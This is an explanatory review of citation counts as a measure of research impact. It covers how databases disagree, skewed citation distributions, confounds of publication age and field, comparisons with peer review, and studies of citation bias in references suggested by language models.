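# Citation counts as a measure of scientific impact: the effects of publication age, field size and type of contribution

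## What is a citation count, and who uses it to judge impact?

A scientific paper ends with a list of references to earlier works that its authors relied on or argued with. Each reference is a citation of the work it identifies, and a paper's citation count is the number of later documents in a given database that cite it. People read that number as a sign of the paper's impact, meaning its effect on later research.

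Authors write references, which a company or nonprofit turns into citation counts. It gathers millions of reference lists, works out which document each entry points to, and adds up the results. Databases that gather different lists, or match entries to documents differently, can have different counts for the same paper, so the definition includes the phrase "in a given database."

### The databases and why they disagree

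Eugene Garfield started the Science Citation Index in 1963 with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). It grew into Web of Science, which had almost no competitors until 2004, when the publisher Elsevier launched Scopus with more journals, especially in the social sciences and humanities and in languages other than English. Both sell subscriptions and index a selected set of sources. Google Scholar, also from 2004, is free and indexes the full text of academic documents across the web, so it includes theses, reports and books as well as journal articles, with less control over what gets in. Semantic Scholar is a free search engine with citation graphs from the Allen Institute for AI.

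OpenAlex provides its data for free. A nonprofit launched it in 2022, building partly on a discontinued Microsoft database. It held 271 million works in November 2025, and *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) reports more than 2.8 billion citation links between its works. Much of its information comes from Crossref, an agency where publishers register their papers and, often, their reference lists.

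Databases give different citation counts for the same paper, in good part because they cover different sources. A doctoral thesis that cites a paper can add one to its count in Google Scholar but usually adds nothing in Web of Science. The 2016 paper on ResNet, a design for image-recognition networks, is the most-cited paper of the century so far on a list that Nature's news team compiled in 2025. Its count ranged from 103,756 to 254,074 across five databases, as Bela reported in the South China Morning Post. In another 2025 feature, Nature counted only citations from papers published in 2023, and the count still ranged from 19,826 to 33,339 across three databases.

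Citation databases miss some references. Web of Science and Scopus keep an entry for a cited work even when they do not index the work itself, while OpenAlex discards it. Borrego and Urbano cite a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications held by all three databases. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million. Across all of OpenAlex, 64% of records have no references, so the citations those documents make are not counted. Databases can also list references that an article does not contain. In three journals from a single publisher, one team found that at least 9% of the references recorded at Crossref did not appear in the articles.

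Citation counts also depend on how a database handles different versions of a paper. In machine learning, a paper often exists as a preprint (a draft posted online before or without peer review), as a conference paper and sometimes as a journal article. Google Scholar tends to merge these, while OpenAlex treats them as separate records. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, a factor of 32, according to Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. Their table of top papers, also from OpenAlex, lists the same paper with 21,210 citations, presumably from another of its records. Li and colleagues argue that using a single source consistently leaves relative rankings largely intact. But this holds only if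 splitting affects all papers about equally, and a paper with several versions is more likely to have its citations split than a paper that appeared once.

Citation databases also contain errors. Borrego and Urbano found a Nature article with two OpenAlex records, one showing 66,550 citations and the other 3,729. The journal's website shows 3,473, so the larger figure is probably wrong.

Citation databases can disagree less about averages over many papers than about single papers, so a database that is unreliable for one paper may be good enough for the average of a hundred thousand. *Analysing the coverage of the University of Bologna's bibliographic and citation metadata* (2025) compared mean citations per publication for one university's output and found 36.05 in Scopus, 34.71 in Web of Science and 35.34 in OpenCitations, an open index that draws on Crossref. The three averages cover somewhat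 different sets of papers but lie within 4% of each other.

Donner's *The case for citation count ranges* (July 2026) proposed that databases offer a range as well as a single number. Part of the range would reflect uncertainty about matching, because reference lists contain misspelt names and titles, and a strict matching rule misses citations that a tolerant one catches. The rest would reflect the choice of which editions, translations or preprints to count as part of the work.

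Donner's example is Carl von Clausewitz's book *Vom Kriege* (*On War*), first published in 1832. Its citation count depends on which references are included, and each of the following four counts is defensible. A strict Web of Science search for author, title and year found 43 citing articles. Allowing misspellings, but still only for the first edition, raised the count to 66. Adding other editions and accurately titled translations, with no obvious errors in the name, gave 689, and counting every recognisable reference to the book gave 1,487.

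Citations to a recent paper can also be split between versions. Web of Science and Scopus give preprints their own records, and Donner notes that some preprints have hundreds of "shadow citations" that the journal version's count leaves out. Serhii Nazarovets, a reader of the post, suggested that a database could add up the citations to all versions of a paper, since many Crossref records already link a preprint to its published article.

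### Why the average paper is not typical

Whatever the database, a few papers collect a large part of all citations. Derek de Solla Price showed this in 1965 with one of the earliest editions of the Science Citation Index. As Traag (2025), in *Science of science*, summarises the result, the share of papers with at least c citations falls off roughly as a power law:

Pr(C ≥ c) ∝ 1 / c^(α − 1), with α between 2.5 and 3.

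At α = 3, the share falls in inverse proportion to the square of c, so a hundredth as many papers have ten times as many citations. In 1998, the physicist Sidney Redner also reported an exponent of about 3, using a different data set that included volumes of the journal *Physical Review D*.

Later work has modified this a little. Traag concludes from the literature that citations approximately follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve, and that the heavier power-law tails most likely arise from pooling several such distributions. Papers with no citations may need separate treatment. They have become rarer, as about 70% of articles from the 1920s had none after five years, compared with 10% to 30% of those from the 2000s, except in the humanities.

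In a 2008 study that Traag reviews, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano divided each paper's citation count by the mean for its field and year. The results fitted a lognormal distribution with mean 1 and a spread parameter σ² of about 1.3. The median of that distribution is exp(−σ²/2), or about 0.52, so the median paper has roughly half the average number of citations for its field and year. Under the same distribution, about 72% of papers fall below the average, and the top tenth receive about 44% of all citations.

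A single highly cited paper can also greatly change a group's mean. Li and colleagues collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences and found a median of about 25 citations. Adding "Attention Is All You Need", which they list with 21,210 citations, to a thousand such papers would raise the mean by about 21 but barely change the median. Larger samples help less than one might hope, because in a pure power law with α at or below 3, the variance is infinite and averages converge slowly. Anyone who compares two groups of papers by their means should check whether one or two very highly cited papers account for the difference.

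### Who uses the counts

Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) observe in *Citations, Citation Indicators, and Research Quality* that citations increasingly serve as performance indicators in research policy and within the research system. A hiring committee can check a candidate's Google Scholar profile for the total count and the h-index, the largest number h such that h of the candidate's papers have at least h citations each. Thelwall (2024), in *Quantitative Methods in Research Evaluation*, covers indicators for departments, universities, countries and research funders as well as for single scholars. One edition of the Leiden Ranking of universities uses OpenAlex data. Universities also advertise with citation counts, as in the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*, a news item about the university's papers among the 25 most cited of the century.

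Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, thinks universities should not use such rankings for marketing. In an article that Scientific American carried, he calls raw counts "crude metrics" that some researchers have learnt to manipulate. Thelwall, who is less critical, thinks citation data can inform some evaluations in some fields, but that indicators are never accurate enough to be called quality measures. Traag sees a more basic problem, which is that nobody can observe the quality of research directly, so there is no true value to check an indicator against. Acting on an indicator may also make it invalid, even if it was valid before.

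### The AI Index and its hundred papers

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the 100 most-cited AI publications for each year from 2021 to 2024. According to the appendix, the staff took the 150 most-cited papers of each publication year from OpenAlex and cut them to 100 through "careful review", also using citation data from Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. They dated each paper by its most recent version. Every country where an author's institution is based got one credit per paper, so a paper from American and Chinese institutions counts for both countries, and the national totals add up to more than 100.

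Some of these choices affect which papers are included. A paper whose citations are split across several OpenAlex records may miss the first 150, and checking Google Scholar later will not add it. A preprint from 2022 that was published in a journal in 2024 is compared with other 2024 papers, despite having up to two extra years of citations.

For the two leading countries Stanford HAI reports these numbers of papers in the top 100:

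| Publication year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Other organisations quickly reused the figures. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, prints the country chart under the heading "The Most Influential AI Research". The United Nations University repeats China's rise from 33 to 41 in an account of the research race between the two countries. Stanford HAI itself presents the list as showing which work is gaining the most "recognition and influence".

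The report also warns that the set of papers can change as more citations come in, because citations lag behind publication. Papers from 2021 had about three years longer to collect citations than papers from 2024, so the 2021 list is much closer to settled. The American decline from 64 to 46 may reflect a real change in where influential research happens, but it may also partly reflect which papers gain citations early. Four lists from one edition of the report are not enough to separate these explanations. It would be fairer to compare the 2024 list with the 2021 list as it stood three years earlier.

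### What a count mixes together

The same difficulty arises in comparing any two papers. A count reflects impact, but it also depends on how long the paper has been out, how many people in its field publish and how much they cite, and whether the paper offers a benchmark, method, overview or released model. Chance matters too, such as who happens to come across the paper in its first months. With enough papers, chance evens out, though slowly in data this skewed, but the effects of age, field and type of contribution do not, because they can raise or lower the counts of a whole group of papers together.

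A confound is a factor other than impact that changes citation counts and differs between the papers compared. Suppose paper A appeared in January 2021 and paper B in January 2024, in the same field and with the same type of contribution. At the end of 2025, A has 300 citations and B has 120. Both have averaged 60 citations a year, but A has had five years to collect them and B only two. Age is a confound here because it makes A look two and a half times as influential as B. If both papers had appeared in January 2021, age would still have raised their counts, but it would not have been a confound because it would have been the same for both.

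Dividing by the number of years corrects only roughly for age, because papers do not gather citations at a steady rate. Taking A's count from Google Scholar and B's from OpenAlex would add the database as a second confound. Judging by the factor of 32 for "Attention Is All You Need", the effect of the database could easily be much larger than that of age.

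## How closely do citations follow a paper's influence on later research?

Suppose two papers appeared in the same month and field and made the same type of contribution, but one now has twice as many citations in the same database. Whether it has also had twice the influence depends on why later authors cited each paper.

### Two accounts of why authors cite

The sociologist Robert Merton saw a citation as an acknowledgement that scientists owe to those who freely shared the results they build on. If he is right, each citation marks a use, and a paper's citation count shows roughly how often it has proved useful.

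Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that references are largely a means of persuasion, and that authors who want readers to accept a claim cite work those readers already respect, whether or not it shaped the research. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, mention that authors also cite to give background, to refute a paper or to show an improvement on it, and that they tend to favour well-known scholars, friends and journal editors.

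Defenders of citation counts can reply that these imperfections average out over many citations, but that requires citations that reflect little influence to be spread fairly evenly over papers. The persuasion account gives a reason to doubt that they are. A famous paper persuades better than an obscure one, so it should attract more than its share of such citations. Susan Leigh Star, for instance, complained that authors who cite her classic paper on "boundary objects" tend to miss key characteristics of the concept.

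### What citing authors report

In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much each of two references in a paper they had written had influenced its research choices. In early 2018 the team emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers from 2015, and 9,380 completed the survey, giving data on 17,154 citations. The cited papers came mainly from 15 fields, from immunology to linguistics, and from the years 2000, 2005 and 2010. The team drew the first reference evenly from every percentile of its field's citation ranking for the year, to include obscure papers as well as famous ones. The second usually came from the same field and year and was, on average, more highly cited.

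For 53.6% of the citations, the answer was that the cited paper had a minor influence at most, such as an added sentence in the discussion. Only 17.6% involved a major influence, where the cited paper had motivated the whole project or affected a core part of it, such as the choice of method. The results were broadly similar in all 15 fields.

So most citations don't mark major influence, but contrary to the prediction, citations to famous papers are more likely to do so. Comparing references by the same author, Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a citation had a 6.2% chance of marking major influence if the cited paper had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000.

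One can use this curve to estimate influence from citation counts by assuming, for simplicity, that each citation's chance of reflecting a major influence was the one the curve gives for the paper's count at the time. A paper with 1,000 citations would then have had a major influence on about 140 citing papers. A hundred papers with ten citations each would together have had a major influence on about 77. Raw counts therefore understate the lead of the most-cited papers, though by a factor of less than two in this comparison.

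By the same arithmetic, a paper with ten citations would have had a major influence on an average of 0.8 of the papers citing it. If the chances are independent, about 45% of such papers would have had no major influence on any of them. The difference between 10 and 15 citations is therefore very weak evidence of which of two papers mattered more.

In many fields the curve is nearly flat between 0 and 100 citations, a range that probably includes the vast majority of papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that counts are a reasonable proxy for influence in that range. One of those colleagues sounds harsher in a blog post, *Wha …?* (Duede, 2022), which calls the belief that citations account for influence false in most cases. These statements can both be true. If about half of every paper's citations reflect little influence, the count exaggerates every paper's influence but still puts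 groups of papers in roughly the right order.

Only 15% of the authors responded to the survey, and they were recalling decisions from about three years earlier. They might also have felt obliged to credit famous papers, but those who saw a paper's citation count during the survey reported no more influence than those who did not. Because the survey covered only citing authors, it could not detect influence that did not lead to a citation.

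### Cumulative advantage

As an experiment, a random 15% of the survey forms began with the cited paper's true citation count and its rank in its field and year. Respondents then rated the paper's quality as a percentile, with 50 for a typical paper. For papers in the less-cited half, seeing the count lowered ratings of overall quality by about 3 points, of novelty and significance by nearly 4, and of generalizability by about 5. Ratings of validity also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. For the more-cited half, seeing the count made no substantial difference. When the team fitted the effect as a straight line, they estimated that showing the counts lowered ratings for about 90% of papers.

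These effects are small, at 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, but the respondents had already chosen to cite the papers and may well have known how famous they were. The effects might be larger for readers who find an unfamiliar paper in a search engine that shows its citation count beside the title.

Early differences in citation counts can grow if low counts put readers off. Papers that already have many citations tend to gain more because they have them, which is known as cumulative advantage. Merton named it the Matthew effect in 1968, and Derek de Solla Price modelled it mathematically in 1976.

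A simple model shows how strongly a paper's existing citations can affect its later ones. Two papers are equally good, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to that paper's citations plus one. The first citation is equally likely to go to either paper. The paper that gets it then has a 2/3 chance of getting the second, and if it does, a 3/4 chance of getting the third. After 100 citations, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, so there is about a 51% chance that one paper has at least 75. If every citation were an independent coin toss, that chance would be less than one in a million.

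Two papers of equal merit can therefore end up with very different citation counts. Real gaps may not arise this way, because better papers would also get more citations both early and late. The experiment establishes that a displayed citation count affects a paper's perceived quality, but the evidence for the later links is correlational. Researchers found highly cited papers earlier in their projects, more often found them through colleagues or talks, and knew their contents better. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that differences in underlying quality remain the main cause of citation gaps.

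Cumulative advantage also weakens the link between a paper's influence and its quality. A paper that researchers read closely because it is famous may change what they do. Its citation count can then reflect its influence fairly well even though it is a poor guide to how good the paper was.

### Agreement with British peer review

Citation counts can also be compared with experts' grades, though these measure quality, of which influence is only one part. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels give each submitted work between one star and four ("world-leading") for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall and colleagues compared provisional scores from the 2021 exercise with citation counts, adjusted for field and year, for 87,739 journal articles. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5 across the 34 fields.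 At 0.5, citations account for a quarter of the variation in scores. No field had a citation level above which every article was excellent.

Thelwall and colleagues summarise an older analysis of articles from 2008, in which the correlation between citation counts and peer-review scores was 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology, but typically below 0.3 in the social sciences, arts and humanities. One explanation is that humanities scholars have less need to build on one another's results. The figures are approximate because the analysis counted some articles more than once when several universities submitted them.

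Low agreement between citations and reviewers' scores is partly due to the reviewers. Each REF assessor had roughly a year to score about 370 works, many outside their expertise. But 11 of the panels could look at citation data when two assessors disagreed, which would make the agreement look better than it is.

Citations agree with peer review much more closely for whole departments than for single publications. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, Traag and Waltman (2018) used the 2014 exercise to compare the share of each university's papers in a field that were among the most-cited tenth with the share of its submissions in that field that received four stars. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, chemistry and public health. An official report had found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 for single publications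 in the same exercise. The 2022 review *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* lists a similar contrast for music in 2001, with a correlation of about 0.8 for departments' citations and 0.46 for individual citation counts.

Averaging can produce this difference by itself. Suppose merit varies between universities with variance B and among papers at the same university with variance W, and that citations and reviewers each measure it with an independent error of variance E. For averages over n papers, the correlation between the two measures is

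r(n) = (B + W/n) / (B + (W + E)/n).

With B = 0.05, W = 0.25 and E = 0.7, it is 0.30 for single papers and 0.88 for averages of a hundred papers. It is higher for the averages because most of the error cancels out, not because the measures are any better.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If reviewers and citing authors both favour famous universities, averaging will not remove that shared bias, which will raise the correlation. Totals are even more misleading, because a large department has more papers of every kind. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.39 between the two percentages but 0.96 between the total numbers of papers. The evidence supports using citations to compare physics departments by their averages, but not to rank two physicists' papers or two mathematics departments.

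### The NeurIPS comparison

In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the programme, looked up these papers' citations seven years later for *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among accepted papers, they found no detectable relation between reviewers' quality scores and the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.051, standard error 0.049). Answers to a separate yes-or-no question about potential impact had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.16. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to judge and to use.

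Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.22 between quality scores and citations for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) offers restricted range as a less damning explanation. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities hardly varies, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. A rough calculation suggests that this explains much of the weak correlation among accepted papers. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.30 among all submissions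 and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.051 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so restricted range may not explain all of the weakness.

The review scores were also noisy. The chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other did. A near-zero correlation between review scores and citation counts therefore shows only that neither can substitute for the other among papers that have already passed review. It does not show that citations fail to follow quality, since both measures may be inaccurate.

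### Seminal papers and test-of-time awards

Herrmannova, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Do Citations and Readership Identify Seminal Publications?*, asked staff and research students at the Open University in the UK to name a seminal paper and a literature review in their area. They named 166 seminal papers and 148 reviews. The seminal papers had a median of 249 citations in Google Scholar, and the reviews had a median of 109. But labelling every paper above a certain citation count as seminal was right only 63% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling all of them as seminal.

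Even that modest gain may come from age, since the seminal papers were about nine years older on average. When Herrmannova and colleagues applied the rule separately within each publication year, accuracy fell to 55%. Calling every remaining paper a review would have been 57% accurate. The test therefore gives little evidence that citations can distinguish seminal papers from reviews once age is accounted for, though it does not prove that they can't, because the groups were tiny and such a rule is hard to fit to so few papers.

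Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *CAUSALCITE*, tried to build something better than a count, by asking how the papers that cite a given work would have fared if that work had never appeared. Take paper a, and a later paper b that cites it. The method looks for papers from the same year as b, on similar topics, that do not build on a, directly or through other papers. A language model turns titles and abstracts into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. Up to ten of the closest matches stand in for what b would have been without a:

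effect of a on b = log₁₀(citations of b) − weighted mean of log₁₀(citations of the matches).

The average over the papers that cite a gives its average causal impact, and the sum gives its total causal impact.

Matching papers on year and topic controls for two confounders. The method also deletes phrases such as "90% accuracy" from the abstracts so that it does not match papers on performance. Performance may be a mediator, meaning that an earlier paper, a, affects a later paper, b, partly by improving b's performance. Comparing b only with papers that perform equally well would then hide that part of a's effect.

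The transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", has an average causal impact of 0.771 on a base-10 log scale, which means that papers citing it have typically received almost six times as many citations as the papers they were matched with. For RoBERTa, a later language model built on the transformer, the ratio is about three.

Kumar and colleagues tested the measure on 1,037 papers that citing authors had labelled as significant or not significant to their own work. It matched 80.3% of the labels, compared with 71.3% for citation counts. They also compared each of 72 winners of test-of-time awards, which conferences give to older papers of lasting importance, with ten other papers from the same conference and year. The correlation with winning was 0.64 for total causal impact and 0.49 for citation counts.

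Citations thus help identify which papers last, at least when picking out a few award winners among hundreds of papers of the same age. But award committees can see citation counts, so some of the agreement may be circular. CausalCite also uses citations as its outcome, and it does not adjust for who the authors are. If well-known groups are more likely to cite the transformer paper, part of that sixfold ratio reflects their fame.

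### References chosen by language models

All of this evidence is about citations that people chose. Authors now also use language models to find references and draft text, which could change what a citation means and who gets cited.

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements without a search tool. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias toward highly cited work remained after controlling for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results. Part of the reason may be that models reproduce references to famous papers more reliably, since GPT-4 tended to invent references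 where the papers had cited less-known work.

Newer language models still favor highly cited papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, masked citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models, including GPT-5.1, fill them in. The papers the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors chose. The gap was much smaller when a model cited work to disagree with it, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than the authors did. The models also cited work critically less often than the authors. The human bias toward citing oneself and one's direct collaborators nearly vanished, with such citations falling from 7% to 10% among the authors to at most 1.6% when the models chose.

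Both tests rely on models' memory. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the influence of memory and fame as far as they could in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*. They gathered 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt showed 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and allowed at most ten citations. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the publication years and left out citation counts. If models had chosen at random, the most-cited tenth of the papers would have received 15.6% of citations. With eleven models from three companies, that tenth received between 23.3% and 30.2%.

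The models' preferences also largely agreed, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between two models. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration of citations. Alemohammad and colleagues call this citation monoculture. Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their pooled choices looked random, with 18.9% of citations going to the top tenth of papers against 18.7% expected by chance. This human comparison is weak because one expert did most of the task and all the papers came from a single topic.

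This differs from cumulative advantage because the models could not see which papers were already popular. They favoured papers on core methods over applied ones, even after other models had reworded the abstracts. They may have learned this preference from past citations, or they may just have similar criteria for what makes a paper citable. Either way, if many authors accepted such suggestions, a thousand citations would no longer represent a thousand separate judgements, and errors that usually cancel out in an average would add up.

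In actual use, however, one AI research assistant concentrated its citations on the most-cited papers less than human authors did. Asta, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches a database of papers before it writes an answer. In *Making AI citations count with Asta*, Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) compared its citations with those in papers from the same months of 2025. The 1% of papers that Asta cited most received 10.4% of its citations, while the 1% that human authors cited most received 23.2% of theirs. These figures come from a November 2026 correction, as the original comparison exaggerated the gap because Asta had made far fewer citations than the human authors.

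Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that people may cite the same few classics in papers on many subjects, while Asta includes only work relevant to the user's question. The spread of citations could also depend on which questions users ask. The result describes the total output of one search-based system, so it does not contradict the tests of memory. It also cannot show whether Asta treats any particular paper fairly.

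*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that researchers who have started drafting manuscripts with language models cite more varied work than before, including more books and more young and less-cited documents. This casts doubt on the simple account that language models make famous papers more famous. But researchers who adopt these models may differ from those who don't, and they may still choose their references themselves. The bias toward highly cited papers is well established for models that cite from memory, but its effect on the citation counts of published papers remains uncertain.

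## How does the time since publication change a paper's count?

Age affects a paper's citation count in three ways. An older paper has had longer to collect citations. Attention to a paper also rises and then falls, so its third year may bring five times as many citations as its sixteenth. And researchers as a whole give more citations every year, because they publish more papers with longer reference lists. Dividing a count by the paper's age corrects for the extra time, but not for changes in attention or in the total number of citations given.

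### The rise and fall of attention

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled how a single paper's count grows. They assumed that papers benefit from cumulative advantage, that interest in every paper eventually fades, and that papers differ in how strongly researchers respond to them. If c is the count at time t after publication, these assumptions amount to

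dc/dt = λ(c + m)P(t),

where P(t) is the attention that goes to the paper at age t. It follows a lognormal curve, which climbs quickly to a peak and falls off slowly. The solution is

c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and here gives the fraction of its lifetime attention that the paper has already received. The paper has received half by time exp(μ), the median ageing time, and a larger σ spreads the attention over a longer period. The constant m is the average number of references in a new paper. It also gives an uncited paper some chance of a first citation. Wang and colleagues set m to 30 and say their results do not depend on the choice.

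The remaining symbol, λ, is the paper's "relative fitness". Wang and colleagues choose the value of λ that best fits the paper's citation history, and do not measure novelty or importance separately. This value therefore describes how the research community responded to the paper, for good or bad reasons, and not necessarily the paper's quality.

Suppose that m is 30, λ is 1.5, σ is 1 and the median ageing time is 4 years. After 4 years Φ is exactly 0.5, so the count is 30 × (exp(0.75) − 1), or about 34. The same calculation for other ages gives:

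| Years since publication | Citation count | Count divided by age | Citations in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 34 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 63 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 89 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Although the paper and its λ stay the same, its average number of citations per year is about 50% higher at 4 years than at 16, and 26% higher at 4 years than at 2. Dividing by age therefore favours papers of intermediate age over new and old ones.

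As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the count approaches m(exp(λ) − 1), which is about 104 citations in this example. The paper has only a third of them at its median ageing time, because being better known later helps it attract more citations. This cumulative advantage also magnifies differences in λ. Raising λ from 1.5 to 2 increases the lifetime total from 104 to 192.

A journal's impact factor can fall even as its papers' lifetime citations rise, if those citations arrive more slowly. The impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. The impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade. But when Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the journal's papers, they found that the expected lifetime total had risen from 366 citations in 1996 to 573 in 2005. The median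 ageing time had grown from 2.4 to 4 years, so fewer of the citations arrived soon enough to affect the impact factor.

### How well do early counts predict later ones?

Analysts usually give papers equal time by counting only the citations received within a fixed period after publication, called a citation window. A three-year window excludes citations that a 2015 paper received after 2018, so it and a 2020 paper have equal time to collect citations. But a three-year count does not distinguish a paper that will matter for decades from one that only caught on quickly.

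In the earlier example, paper A had 300 citations after five years and paper B had 120 after two. With m = 30 and σ = 1 in the formula, B's 120 citations fit a median ageing time of one year, which would give it about 195 citations at age five. They fit a median ageing time of four years equally well, which would give it about 1,400. We therefore can't tell from B's two-year count alone whether it will have fewer citations than A at age five or far more.

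A full yearly history contains more information than a single count. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s and predicted a range for each paper's count 30 years after publication. The true count fell within the range for 93.5% of the papers, but a wide enough range will contain almost any count. Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019), in *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations*, quote a 2014 objection by Wang, Mei and Hicks (a different Wang), who found "enormous prediction errors" and thought the short-term count predicted better than the model.

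Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, tested the model over a longer period. They fitted it to the first ten years of citations for each of 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, then predicted the count at 50 years. They compared this with the naive prediction that a paper would never get another citation. The naive prediction did best for the 36% of papers whose citations had come earliest. The model did clearly better for the rest, which counts against the critics, although most evaluators have less than ten years of data.

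The model did worst on a group of 374 late risers, with an average error of about 40%. These papers received only 7% of their 50-year total in the first two years, and their counts at that point were similar to those of the other papers. Yet about 60% of them ended up among the most-cited tenth of the sample, which implies that the group made up nearly half of the top tenth but only 8% of all the papers.

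Early citation counts do fairly well at putting ordinary papers in roughly the right order, which is much easier than picking out the very top papers half a century ahead. Reia and Fontanari therefore go too far when they conclude that citation counts are "essentially worthless" for evaluation because nobody can recognise the future top papers early.

The best evidence for this comes from Ipeirotis and Tian (2021), in *Percentile in Percentile*, whose current version uses data from October 2026. They ranked each of 7.2 million articles from 1980 to 1995 by citations against others from the same year. An article's rank after one year had a correlation of 0.72 with its rank at age ten, compared with 0.91 for its rank after three years and 0.96 after five. The three-year rank had a correlation of 0.84 with the rank at age 30. Individual articles still moved by an average of 8.6 percentile points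 between ages three and ten.

Fields differ in how soon the ranking of papers by citations settles. Ipeirotis and Tian found that the correlation between papers' rankings at ages three and ten was 0.93 in biology and 0.91 in physics, medicine and computer science, but only 0.79 in history and 0.75 in art. Rankings in law and the humanities took about five years to get as close to their final order as those in the sciences did in three.

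Abramo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted the nine-year citation counts of 123,128 Italian publications from 2004 to 2006, using each paper's three-year count and its journal's impact factor. On average, the predictions explained 83% of the variation in clinical medicine, 77% in engineering, 73% in economics and 69% in mathematics. The figure also differed widely within broad fields. It was 97% for nuclear physics and 65% for applied physics.

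These percentages slightly overstate how well the three-year count predicts later citations. The nine-year count includes the first three years, so the two counts would be correlated even if the later citations were random. Half of the predictions for individual papers were off by more than 40%, and errors were largest for papers with few early citations. The journal's impact factor improved predictions mainly in the first two years, when the paper's own count contained little information.

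*Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) reports less encouraging results from older work by the same Wang who later criticised the model. Wang found low correlations between short-window counts and totals after 31 years, especially for highly cited papers. Restricted range may partly explain the low correlations for highly cited papers, as in the NeurIPS comparison.

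Groups of papers can be assessed over a shorter citation window than single papers, because papers that gain citations quickly partly offset those that gain them slowly. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) concludes that, above the level of the single publication, indicators are fairly insensitive to the length of the window. A short window is therefore less of a concern when comparing two similar physics departments than when comparing two types of paper, since one type may systematically gain citations faster than the other.

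### Papers that gain recognition late

Some papers go almost unnoticed for decades and then become famous. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Earlier studies counted them by setting a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of later citations, so the number they found depended on these thresholds. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the thresholds with a score, the beauty coefficient B.

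To calculate B, one plots a paper's citations in each year and draws a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to that peak, one subtracts the actual number of citations from the line's value and divides the difference by the actual number, or by 1 if the paper had no citations that year. B is the sum of the results. A paper whose yearly citations grow by the same amount each year until the peak scores 0, and a paper that rises early and then levels off scores below 0.

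If a paper has no citations before its peak year T, when it gets n citations, the formula reduces to B = n(T − 1)/2. A paper that gets its first 20 citations in a peak in year 10 scores 90, and one with the same peak in year 20 scores 190.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. Most scores were low, but they ranged up to 11,600 with no gap separating sleeping beauties from normal papers, so how common late recognition is depends on the cutoff chosen. The top 1% of papers score at least 33, which is roughly the score of a paper with no citations until its seventh year and 11 in that year. Delays of that length are uncommon but not extremely rare, since 1% of this data set is more than 200,000 papers.

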